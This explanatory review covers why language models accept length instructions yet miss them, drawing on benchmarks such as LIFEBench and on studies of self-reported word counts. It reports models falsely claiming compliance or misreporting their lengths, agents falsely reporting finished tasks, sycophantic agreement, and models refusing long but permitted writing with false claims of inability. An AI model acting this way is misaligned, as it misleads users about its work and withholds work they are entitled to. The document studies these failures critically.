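# Why language models acknowledge length instructions yet fail to follow them

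## Length instructions, agreement and how language models write

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users often tell them how long an answer should be, for example by asking for a 100-word summary, an essay of at least 2,000 words, or a short reply. Models usually accept these instructions explicitly, but often write an answer of a different length.

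Suppose a user pastes in a news article and asks for a summary of exactly 100 words. The model opens with "Sure! Here is a 100-word summary", writes about 140 words, and closes with the note "(100 words)". The summary may be good, but it is too long, and both of the model's statements about its length are false. Missing the target is common. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models in *LIFEBench* and found that most of them did badly on exact length targets.

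### One token at a time

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and a token is often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including the user's request, and calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

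The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which represents no text. At every step, the software can pick either this token, which ends the answer, or one that continues the text. The procedure doesn't keep a running count of words.

In the exchange above, the model wrote "Here is a 100-word summary" before any of the summary existed, and the software does not go back to correct those words. Hitting the target also takes more than a high probability of stopping after word 100. Text normally ends where a sentence ends, so the model has to prepare in advance for its last sentence to finish there. Newer "reasoning" models have an advantage because they write working notes before the visible answer, where they can draft and count. Zhang and colleagues saw some models do this, with modest gains.

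The model learns from its training texts when to choose the end-of-sequence token, and it can learn to do so too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, reviews cases of both. Translation models can give short outputs too much probability and stop early, while models trained on long captions can continue after they have covered everything in the picture. An older study, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), compared networks trained to predict the token with otherwise identical networks that were not. Those trained to predict it tracked length in their internal states, but this tracking broke down on texts longer than their training examples. A model can therefore have some sense of length without a built-in word counter.

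Software can also end an answer from outside. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, lists separate codes for an answer that the model finished itself and one that reached a limit set by the developer. The limit is a number of tokens, and the software cuts the text off there, even in mid-sentence. OpenAI's guide to response length pairs a request for about 80 words with a cap of 120 tokens, which leaves the model a little room to finish. The guide notes that there is no setting for a minimum length, so a developer who wants a long answer has to ask for it in the prompt. An answer cut off at a cap doesn't show whether the model followed a length instruction, so the rest of this discussion concerns answers that models end themselves.

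### Tokens and words

Users count words, but models write tokens, which do not correspond one to one with words because of how developers build the vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains the usual method, byte-pair encoding, with a toy example. In the string "abcababc", the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols is "ab", so the method replaces it with a new symbol, "d", giving "dcddc". The most frequent pair is then "dc", which becomes "e", reducing the original eight characters to three tokens, "ede". After many such rounds on a large body of real text, most common words have their own token, while rarer words remain split into several.

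Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, ran an English word list through the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Only 6,015 of the words were a single token, while 37,012 took two and 26,283 took three. Spaces and capitals also change how text is tokenized, so "World" at the start of a sentence and "world" in the middle of one are different tokens.

A short sentence shows the split. Sanders (2022), in *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to OpenAI's tokenizing software, gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which one of OpenAI's encodings divides like this:

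| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t | ik | token | is | great | ! |

That makes three words and six tokens. The sentence is an extreme case because its first word is a made-up name. For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about 75 words per 100 tokens, and notes that the ratio varies by model and language.

By that rule, a 100-word summary needs about 133 tokens, and the 140-word summary in the illustration used nearly 190. Tokens make words harder to count, but they don't explain why an answer would come out too long. A model that confused the two units and wrote 100 tokens when asked for 100 words would stop at around 75 words.

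### Kinds of length instruction

Zhang and colleagues sort numerical length instructions into "equal to", "at most" and "at least". People also give vague instructions, which contain no number, and standing instructions, which a user or developer states once for all later answers. Whether a 140-word answer fails depends on which kind of instruction the model received.

| Kind | Example | Does a 140-word answer comply? |
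| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | "Write exactly 100 words." | No |
| At most | "Use no more than 100 words." | No |
| At least | "Write at least 100 words." | Yes |
| Vague | "Be brief." | A matter of judgment |
| Standing | "Keep all your answers under 100 words." | No, and every later answer needs its own check |

The kinds of length instruction also differ in how much precision they require. A model with a poor sense of length can obey "at most 100 words" by writing 50, and "at least 100" by writing 300, but it cannot meet an exact target by leaving a margin. A good score on "at most" instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model can measure its output.

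Compliance with vague instructions is hard to measure, because a word count can't settle whether an answer was "brief". A researcher can ask the same question with and without the instruction and compare the lengths of the answers, or ask people to judge. Vague instructions are very common, and many are also standing instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* suggests that developers add "Keep outputs reasonably concise" near the end of a long system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had added a similar line to the system prompt in its own product, telling Claude to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise".

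### Promises, restatements and claims

An acknowledgement is any statement by a model that it accepts, remembers or has met an instruction. Its timing determines what it could be evidence of.

A model that promises a length, as in "Here is a 100-word summary", does so before writing the text, so the promise can at best reflect a plan. To learn whether the promise affects the length, a researcher has to compare promised lengths with actual word counts, and ideally also measure the length of responses without a promise.

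Asking a model to restate an instruction tests whether it remembers it. Suppose a user asks for answers under 50 words, and ten messages later the answers run to 200. If the model can still repeat the rule correctly, forgetting is a poor explanation. DriftBench, the benchmark in *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), applies this idea to many kinds of rules. Its main measure, the "knows-but-violates" rate, covers conversations in which the model breaks a rule but can still restate the rules accurately at the end.

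A claim of compliance, like the "(100 words)" in the illustration, comes after the text, so the model could have based it on a count. It could equally have copied the number from the request. Checking whether the claim changes with the true length can distinguish the two. If a model writes "(100 words)" under both a 90-word summary and a 140-word one, it is copying the number from the request, and its note is not evidence of the answer's length.

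A model might promise 100 words, write 140, and correctly report 140. It would have broken its promise, but its length awareness, the ability to state how long its own text is, would be fine. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) separates these failures in a study of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) by scoring what an agent agreed to do, what it did, and whether it falsely reported having finished. The say–do gap is the rate of verbal compliance minus the rate of actual compliance. If a model accepts 100 percent of length instructions and meets 60 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points.

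If a model accepts every instruction, this gap is the same as its failure rate and doesn't show why the failures happen. Researchers can at least measure length from the answer itself, whereas Shin needed logs of the agents' actions. He had told agents to open files one by one, and the text of a final answer doesn't show whether an agent did so.

### How training makes an assistant

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage could affect how long its answers are and how readily it agrees.

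In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token on an enormous collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as generally not yet suited to practical use. If asked for a 100-word summary, a base model may continue the text with another request instead of writing the summary.

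In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes this stage as teaching form. That form can include a cheerful opening line, and it includes the point at which answers usually stop, because every example ends somewhere. If nobody counts the words, an example labeled as a 100-word summary may contain 130, and the model still learns from it.

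Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between answers. In the standard version, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. With either method, the language model learns whatever the comparisons favour, including things nobody meant to teach. For example, if people tend to prefer the fuller of two summaries without counting words, a reward model can acquire a length bias, a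 tendency to score answers by their length.

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned judge with a program. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes, the program usually compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs the code that the model wrote. A very simple program can count words, so developers could reward correct length directly. But the reward covers only what the program checks, and a check on the final answer to a maths problem doesn't measure whether the explanation stayed under 50 words.

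### Three candidate explanations

One explanation is that models cannot measure the length of their output well enough. Zhang and colleagues call a model's inability to recognise how many words it has written a core bottleneck, although they say only that it "might contribute" to the failures. If this explanation is right, models should write too much about as often as too little, since a bad estimate is as likely to be low as high. Errors should also grow with the length requested, because an estimate that is off by a tenth is off by ten words in a hundred and a hundred words in a thousand. Models' claims of compliance should be unreliable too, and giving the model an accurate count should help a lot.

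Another explanation is that training rewards long answers. If so, answers should tend to run too long, breaking "at most" limits much more often than "at least" ones, and vague requests for brevity should have less effect than users want. This bias should appear or strengthen after preference training. A broader version is that training favours some typical length, so models would overshoot short requests and undershoot very long ones. Bad measurement would also cause errors in both directions, but repeating one request many times can distinguish the two explanations. Bad measurement should scatter the answers around the target, while a favoured length should shift them all in the same direction.

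Models differ in how long their answers usually are. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Opus 5 gives longer answers by default than earlier Opus models. It says that turning down the setting for how much the model thinks does not reliably shorten them, but that a short instruction to be concise works. This is a vendor's advice rather than a measurement, but if it is right, instructions can at least partly overcome a model's default length.

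The remaining explanation is that agreeing to a length does not determine how long the answer will be. On this view, a model writes "Sure! Here is a 100-word summary" because that is how answers to such requests begin, and something else determines where the answer ends. If so, models should accept length instructions equally often whether or not they go on to comply. If acceptance did reflect a workable plan, models should hedge or decline more often when they are about to miss the requested length, for instance by offering "roughly 100 words".

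Research on a subject other than length shows that models can state a commitment and then fail to keep it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. They then put the models in such situations and challenged their decisions. Across 5,760 runs, every model professed strong commitment to policy under every condition, but the models differed significantly in how often they followed it, so their statements could not be used to predict which would resist the pressure. However, a general statement of principle differs from a promise about the length of one summary, and a model may find it easier to keep to a word limit than to resist a manager.

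Models' readiness to agree may come from training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the open model OLMo-3-7B through its training stages. The rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with the user regardless of merit, more than doubled after direct preference optimization and stayed high through the training on verifiable rewards. This result makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't test it, because agreeing with an opinion is different from accepting an instruction.

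Even if the empty agreement explanation is correct, it would account only for the false promise in the illustration, not for why the summary came to 140 words instead of 70. One of the other two explanations would be needed to explain the length, and all three could be true of the same model at once.

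## Benchmarks: how far models miss the length they are asked for

The first benchmarks for length instructions tested upper limits on fairly short answers. AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI, both from 2024, added length limits to two established collections of chat requests, and models often broke the limits. Zhang and colleagues built LIFEBench a year later because such tests covered a narrow range of lengths and few kinds of instruction. Later papers on length use LIFEBench.

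### What LIFEBench contains

LIFEBench starts from 360 requests, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 summaries. Zhang and colleagues kept only requests that could reasonably have either a short or a long answer. They left out translation, where the source text largely fixes the length, and questions such as "what is 3+5?", where a 2,000-word answer would not be useful.

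Each request appears in 30 versions, one for each combination of ten target lengths and three control methods ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which gives 10,800 prompts in all. The targets double from 16 up to 8,192, counted in words for English and characters for Chinese. Every length instruction follows the same template. For example, one prompt includes part of Frederick Douglass's autobiography and an instruction that the summary "must be equal to 128 words long".

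Some combinations of task and target length are odd. For example, the texts to summarise are 10,000 to 15,000 words long, so a summary that meets the longest target is more than half as long as the original.

### Two ways to score a miss

The simpler measure is Length Deviation (LD), the size of the miss as a share of the target:

LD = (output − target) / target

The 140-word answer to a request for 100 words has an LD of +0.4, meaning it is 40 percent too long. When researchers average LD over many answers, overshoots and undershoots cancel out, so for exact targets Zhang and colleagues report the average size of the miss and ignore its direction. A few enormous answers can still dominate that average, because an answer can't be more than 100 percent too short but can be any amount too long.

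The second measure, Length Score, avoids this by converting each miss into a number between 0 and 100. For exact targets:

- if the answer is too short, the score is 100 × e^(5 × LD)
- if the answer is too long, the score is 100 × e^(−2 × LD)

For a target of 100 words, that gives:

| Words written | Length Deviation | Length Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | −50% | 8 |
| 90 | −10% | 61 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
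| 110 | +10% | 82 |
| 125 | +25% | 61 |
| 140 | +40% | 45 |
| 150 | +50% | 37 |

An answer that is 10 words too short scores the same as one that is 25 words too long. Zhang and colleagues penalize short answers more heavily because a user can delete surplus text but has to write any text that is missing. This weighting is reasonable for someone who wants a draft, but less so for someone filling in a form that rejects anything over 100 words.

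The asymmetry also matters for working out why models miss, because a model can raise its score by aiming too long, without getting more precise. Suppose a model is asked for 100 words and always lands 20 words from where it aims, too long and too short equally often. If it aims for 100 words, it writes 80 or 120 and averages a score of 52. If it aims for 120, it writes 100 or 140 and averages 72. Other researchers treat both directions alike. In *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to hit word targets, the reward is 1 minus the deviation as a fraction of the target, so 50 words and 150 words both earn 0.5 when the target is 100.

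The two LIFEBench measures can rank models in opposite orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on missed exact targets by 33 percent on average, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, missed by 19 percent. But Claude had the better Length Score, 61.3 against 57.6. A few very long answers would produce this pattern, because each adds a lot to the average deviation but can lose at most 100 points.

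### What the 2025 models did

On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 61.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.0. All three are reasoning models, but reasoning did not reliably help. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7, lower than the same company's non-reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3, at 54.3.

Models did far better when the instruction set a maximum or minimum length instead of an exact one. Nineteen scored above 90 on "at most" instructions, and six did on "at least". GPT-4o scored 49.1 on exact targets, 97.0 on "at most" and 72.6 on "at least". *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses only the exact targets from LIFEBench because they are the hardest case.

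Scores also depended heavily on the target length. For targets up to 128 words, o3-mini stayed above 80 and Gemini 2.5 Pro above 70, but eight models scored below 60. Between 256 and 2,048 words, o3-mini stayed above 70, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 81 to 37. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored above 40.

The score depends on percentage error, so a model that always misjudged its length by a tenth would score the same at 8,192 words as at 16. The scores fell because the models' errors grew faster than the targets, which means misjudging length by a constant percentage can't be the whole explanation.

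A preference for a particular length would explain more of the failure, but a general preference for long answers would not, since 25 of the 26 models scored higher on "at most" than on "at least". The two scores use separate formulas, so small differences mean little, but many of these differences are large. A model that tends to write a few hundred words will satisfy "at most 4,096 words" and fail "at least 4,096 words", and four of LIFEBench's ten targets are above 1,000 words. Zhang and colleagues also plot the lengths of four models' answers, and all four models wrote too much for short limits and too little for long ones.

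Training models specifically to write long texts also seems to have moved their usual length rather than taught them to adjust it. LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B scored 22 points higher than its base model at 8,192 words. But its average score over all exact targets was 31.9, against 38.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so it must have done worse at other lengths. Suri-I-ORPO, also trained for long texts, missed exact targets by 506 percent on average. It must have written far too much, since a text can't fall short by more than 100 percent.

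### Task, language and input

Of the 26 models, 19 did worst on summaries and 14 did best on creative writing. Summaries could be harder because of the task itself or because the source texts are long. To test this, Zhang and colleagues cut some of the source texts to under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 words, or more than 5,000, and asked models to continue the text instead of summarising it, so that only the input length varied. Scores fell markedly with longer inputs for 21 models, by up to 13.6 points, so long inputs are at least part of the problem.

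Nearly all the models did worse in Chinese than in English, and most tended to write too much when the instructions were in Chinese. The Chinese targets are in characters and the English ones are in words, so the models may be worse at Chinese or worse at counting characters.

### The longest answers that vendors advertise

Vendors publish a maximum output length for their models, such as 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o and 100,000 for o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could come close to these limits. They asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly the maximum if a model's limit was lower. They used 320 prompts, leaving out the summaries, and discarded answers padded with repeated text.

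The test was lenient because it covered only each model's longest answers. In the longest tenth of each model's answers, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the length in the prompt. In the longest quarter, only Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B did.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models that fell short did so because their maximum output length was low. The others stopped well before their maximum, and some declined the task or broke off early. Zhang and colleagues call this a discrepancy between what vendors claim and what models do. A published maximum is only a cap, so a model can stop far below it without making the vendor's claim false, but users who see "100,000 tokens" and expect a novel-length output will be disappointed.

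### Scores for newer models

LIFEBench's top three models all date from the first half of 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on its original word targets. The closest substitute comes from a different group's paper, *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It introduced LIFEBench-token, an adaptation that asks for tokens instead of words, with targets from 32 to 1,024.

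| Model | Average miss, exact targets | Score, exact | Score, at most | Score, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 74% | 35.5 | 77.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 135% | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 131% | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 87% | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |

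These scores can't be compared with the originals because the unit and the range of targets differ. They are still poor, and the misses are mostly overshoots. Models often exceeded a maximum but almost never fell short of a minimum. GPT-5.4's average miss of 135 percent must include overshoots, because a response can't fall short by more than 100 percent.

Part of the overshoot could come from models treating tokens as words. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a model that wrote 100 English words when asked for 100 tokens would overshoot by about a third, but most of these misses are much larger.

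GPT-4o was tested in both versions. With targets of up to 8,192 words, it scored higher on "at most" instructions (97.0) than on "at least" instructions (72.6), but with targets of up to 1,024 tokens, it scored higher on "at least" (98.5) than on "at most" (77.9). The change of unit may contribute, but a tendency to write a few hundred words would also produce this pattern. Concluding from a benchmark that models write too much or too little therefore requires checking which lengths were requested.

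*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, provides limited evidence on a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test normally caps answers at 3,000 words. Without the cap, GPT-6 Astra wrote three times as much and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed under 1,800 words even without a cap. These figures show how much models' usual lengths differ, but the score measures the quality of the plan, not whether the model kept to the cap.

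### Very short answers

The best word-count data for 2026 models come from much shorter answers. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 simple questions, asking for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, with three attempts at each. It counted every word the user would see and gave no credit for near misses.

Claude Opus 4.8 hit the target 82.3 percent of the time with the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words". GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off managed 62.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.3 percent and Mistral Small 24.7 percent. The average for eleven models was 49.5 percent. (Two Gemini models did much worse, but Zhan and colleagues set them aside because a fault in saving their answers may have been responsible.)

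The misses were small, averaging 0.71 words if exact hits count as zero, and answers were more often too short than too long. In a repeat run with the same instruction, 31.5 percent of answers were too short and 19.3 percent too long. So answers at this scale do not generally tend to run long.

Some of the failures that Zhan and colleagues print are ordinary sentences that are one word off. Asked for five words, GPT-4o mini wrote "The capital of France is Paris", which has six, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote "William Shakespeare wrote Hamlet", which has four. The models seem to have chosen the natural sentence over one of the right length, although a few examples can't establish how often that happens.

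The study mainly varied the wording of the instruction. When it became "Avoid using any number of words other than N", average compliance fell from 49.5 to 28.9 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance dropped from 54.7 to 4.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. Compliance was also lower with a positive rewording. In a comparison of nine models, it was 54.9 percent for the plain instruction and 36.7 percent for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N".

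The instruction probably wasn't ambiguous, either. Five people judged that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" meant the same as the plain version, but compliance with it was 12.2 points lower.

This is some evidence against the view that models miss only because they can't count. The same model answered the same question with the same target, and presumably could count equally well each time, so something about how the instruction affects the model must also matter. This is also a reason for caution about LIFEBench's scores, since a different template might have changed them.

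### Is length harder than other rules?

IFEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, tests 25 types of instruction that a program can check, including word counts, required keywords and output formats. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *ComplexIF* that leading models now score close to perfect on it. These scores don't show that the models have mastered exact length, since LIFEBench's scores for "at most" instructions were also near the maximum while its scores for exact lengths were below 60.

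IFEval's successors are much harder. Xu and colleagues took their rules from one of them, IFBench, and spread them over conversations. A strong model had shown that every task in these conversations was possible. Overall, the 14 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, met only 37.5 percent of the individual rules, but 90.6 percent of requirements about things like tone or persona. The rules include keeping the length within a range and putting a keyword at an exact position. So models are weak at a larger group of rules about the precise surface of a text, and length is one of them.

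Zhan and colleagues gave six of their models several kinds of rule, which allows a more direct comparison. The figure below for exact counts is the average across those six models.

| Rule, in its plain wording | Answers that complied |
| --- | --- |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89% |
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77% |
| Exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words | 47% |
| Only valid JSON with the right fields | 13% |

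Models found an exact word count harder to follow than a keyword rule, and a range easier than either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58 percent on exact counts and 100 percent on the range. The hardest rule was the format rule, which required the complete output to be valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. Four of the six models scored below 1 percent on it, while DeepSeek Chat scored 71 percent.

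*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a similar split on an even simpler rule, to put the body of a text into lists with dashes. Llama 3 models complied at least 97 percent of the time, Qwen3 34 percent and DeepSeek-R1 7 percent. DeepSeek-R1 can almost certainly produce dashes, so it probably didn't fail for lack of ability. Models evidently break some rules that require no counting, which makes it more plausible that some length failures have nothing to do with counting either.

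Compliance also depends on the unit of length. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, on 36 checkable rules. When a prompt contained a single rule, models complied 44 percent of the time with rules from the hardest third and 94 percent with rules from the easiest third. Exact word counts of around 40 to 60 were among the hardest rules, but models almost always produced the right number of sentences or paragraphs. This favours the measurement explanation, because those are length instructions too, but a short essay has only a few paragraphs to keep track of.

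*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped or made little difference for word counts and letter counts, while its effect on titles, bullet points, keywords and JSON was inconsistent. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning gives a model room to plan and count, though the effect on word counts was not dramatic.

A length instruction often comes with other rules. Vasileva found that each additional rule cut the share of rules that models met by about 8 percent. Given eight rules, models met 41 percent of the individual rules but met all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. With each added rule, compliance with structural rules, which include word counts, fell about twice as much relative to its starting level as compliance with rules about particular words. Xu and colleagues saw no such decline in compliance with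 individual rules, but they tested at most three checkable rules at a time.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) also lists total word count among the rules that models violate most often. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the benchmark adds rules in a fixed order and word count comes right after the topic, which gives it more chances to fail than most rules. The researchers also altered the instructions to provoke violations.

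An exact word count is one of the harder rules that people commonly set, while a limit or a range is not especially hard. Much of the difficulty comes from having to be exact. Under Vasileva's strict marking, a 48-word answer to a request for 50 fails. Few users would complain about that, but they would notice the overshoots of 66 percent or more in LIFEBench-token.

### What a word count leaves out

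A benchmark can show that an answer had 140 words instead of the 100 requested, but any of the three candidate explanations could produce that result. Whether answers are too long or too short helps a little in choosing among the explanations, but GPT-4o's results show that the direction of the error can reverse when the target lengths change.

Most of these benchmarks also don't record whether the model agreed to the length, so they can't measure how often models agree to a length and then miss it. Acknowledgements can affect the scores too. If a model writes "Sure! Here is a 100-word summary:" before a summary of exactly 100 words, a strict count of the whole output would fail it for the six extra words.

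Zhan and colleagues found openings such as "Here is" and "The answer is" in fewer than 0.4 percent of answers under every wording, which makes sense when the whole answer can have only 5 to 12 words. The models still missed about half of their targets with the plain instruction, so they can miss a length without first promising to meet it.

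## Self-reports: what models say about length before and after writing

Nobody seems to have published a study that records whether a model accepts a length limit and then counts the words it writes. Researchers have instead asked models to give the length of an answer as a number, either before or after writing it. This evidence is indirect because a model may answer a direct question about length more carefully than it writes "Here is a 100-word summary".

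### Word counts reported after writing

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can accurately report how much they have written. They took 60 requests from LIFEBench, half in English and half in Chinese, with targets from 128 to 8,192 words. They told models to end each answer with the number of words actually written, "rather than the instructed target".

Most models wrote too much for short targets and too little for long ones, as in the main benchmark. Their reported counts were closer to the target than the real lengths were, which made compliance look better than it was. Models therefore tended to report fewer words than they had written when they overshot, and more when they undershot. For example, a model might write 140 words for a target of 100 and report 120.

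GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested word count regardless of how much it had written. In the main benchmark, its answers to requests for exactly 8,192 words missed the target by 87 percent on average, so its reported count could be wrong by thousands of words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model reports compliance by default, without measuring anything.

The most accurate reports came from o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without reasoning). These models were also among the best at hitting their length targets, although Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reported fewer words than it wrote. This overlap fits the measurement explanation, but it doesn't show that poor length awareness causes the misses, because strong models are better at most tasks.

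Another limitation of the design is that Zhang and colleagues plot both the real and the reported lengths against the target, which doesn't show whether the reported length rises with the real one when the target stays the same. A model could produce the same pattern without tracking the real length, for instance by reporting a little more than the target for short texts and a little less for long ones.

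Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested measuring length separately from writing. They had three small models write 1,000 summaries of US government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that wrote it and asked for its length. The errors grew with the length of the text, though some growth is to be expected because the errors were measured in tokens rather than percentages.

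Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much better at estimating length in words than in tokens, and it was also better at writing to a word target. Its summaries missed targets of 100 to 400 words by 33 words on average, and targets of 100 to 400 tokens by 109 tokens. Both results come from the same model, so general ability can't explain the difference. But Llama may have seen more requests for word counts in training, which could have improved both skills separately.

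In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked models to insert a marker after every 100 words. For short and moderate targets, most models spaced the markers about 100 words apart. In longer texts, some models stopped keeping to this spacing, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left gaps of 50 to 800 words. So most models can roughly track length while they write, at least for a while.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning inserted markers close to 100 words apart at every target length up to 8,192 words, but in the main benchmark it missed exact targets of 8,192 words by 38 percent on average. Losing count can't be the main reason for those misses, unless inserting the markers improved the model's counting.

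### Estimates made before writing

If a promised length reflects a plan, the model must already have some information about how long its answer will be. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for that information with probes, simple predictors trained to read a quantity from a model's internal states.

Dong and colleagues used four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the base model behind each one. The prompts were ordinary questions, such as why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, with no length instruction. They recorded each model's internal states after it had processed the question but before it began its answer. They then let it answer, counted the tokens, and trained a small neural network to predict the count from the recorded states. They tested the network on questions that were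 not in its training data.

The predictions correlated strongly with the real lengths for the chat models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. The correlation also stayed positive when the training and test questions came from different collections, so the probes had learned more than the quirks of one set of questions.

Dong and colleagues then asked the chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it. They gave the base models a few worked examples with correct lengths instead. They scored the estimates with Spearman correlation, which is 1 if ranking the answers by estimated length gives the same order as ranking them by actual length, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The base models scored close to zero and most of the chat models only slightly higher, all far below the probes.

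Dong and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about their upcoming answers than they can report. But the comparison was uneven because the probes were trained on many examples of the model's real answer lengths, while the chat models received none. Tokens are also an awkward unit, as Llama's results in the study by Xiao and colleagues suggest. Dong and colleagues also compared each estimate with an answer from a separate run that didn't ask for an estimate. A model that estimated 200 tokens and then wrote 200 could still have scored badly because its earlier answer had 400.

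Still, the result helps explain the false opening in the 100-word example. When a model begins its answer, its internal states probably hold some information about how long the answer will be. But the model can state a length without using that information, and when the user has just asked for 100 words, repeating that number is easier.

### False statements of inability

Models sometimes refuse length instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe "lazy strategies" that models use to avoid long tasks. Sometimes the model stops early. In a "direct refusal", it declines and writes almost nothing else, as when o3-mini replied, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In a "refusal with attempt", it says that the full length is impossible and then writes something shorter, such as an outline or the first part of a story.

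To count refusals, Zhang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "a single response". They classed an answer with such a phrase as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words, and as a refusal with attempt if it was longer. The search could mistake a character's "I'm sorry" in a story for a refusal, but such errors must be rare, because it found almost no matches for targets up to 1,024 words.

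Models refused a few requests for 2,048 words. At 4,096 words the refusal rate was still below 5 percent for most models, but at 8,192 it passed 10 percent on average and was close to half for o1-mini and o3-mini. The Llama models refused least.

Many of these statements were false. A text of 8,192 English words takes roughly 11,000 tokens, well within o3-mini's published maximum. The model's own results are stronger evidence. The refusal rates are for requests to write exactly 8,192 words, but when asked for at least 8,192, o3-mini fell short by only 12 percent on average. A direct refusal falls short by about 99 percent, so no more than about one answer in eight can have been one. The model was able to write texts of about that length, and whether it said so depended on the wording of the request.

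Other refusals were reasonable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct called an 8,192-word story "far beyond the scope" of a single response. Its maximum output is 8,192 tokens, so the story probably would not have fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to write an 8,192-character summary of a press briefing because a summary should be concise, which is arguably a good objection to the task.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training taught OpenAI's models to refuse very long requests, but they also found refusals in models without that training. They gave four base models the requests for exactly 8,192 words, with worked examples of how to respond.

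| Base model | Average length (words) | Direct refusal | Refusal with attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,090 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 567 | 2.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 913 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1,077 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

They conclude from this that refusals and early stops mainly originate in pretraining. Every base model wrote far less than the target on average, which supports the conclusion for early stops. The evidence is weaker for refusals. The worked examples may have prompted the base models to imitate a chat assistant, and web text now includes many chatbot replies, including apologies. Pretraining on such text could teach a model how assistants decline long tasks without teaching it anything about its own limits. Refusal rates of a few percent also don't explain why o3-mini refused about half the time.

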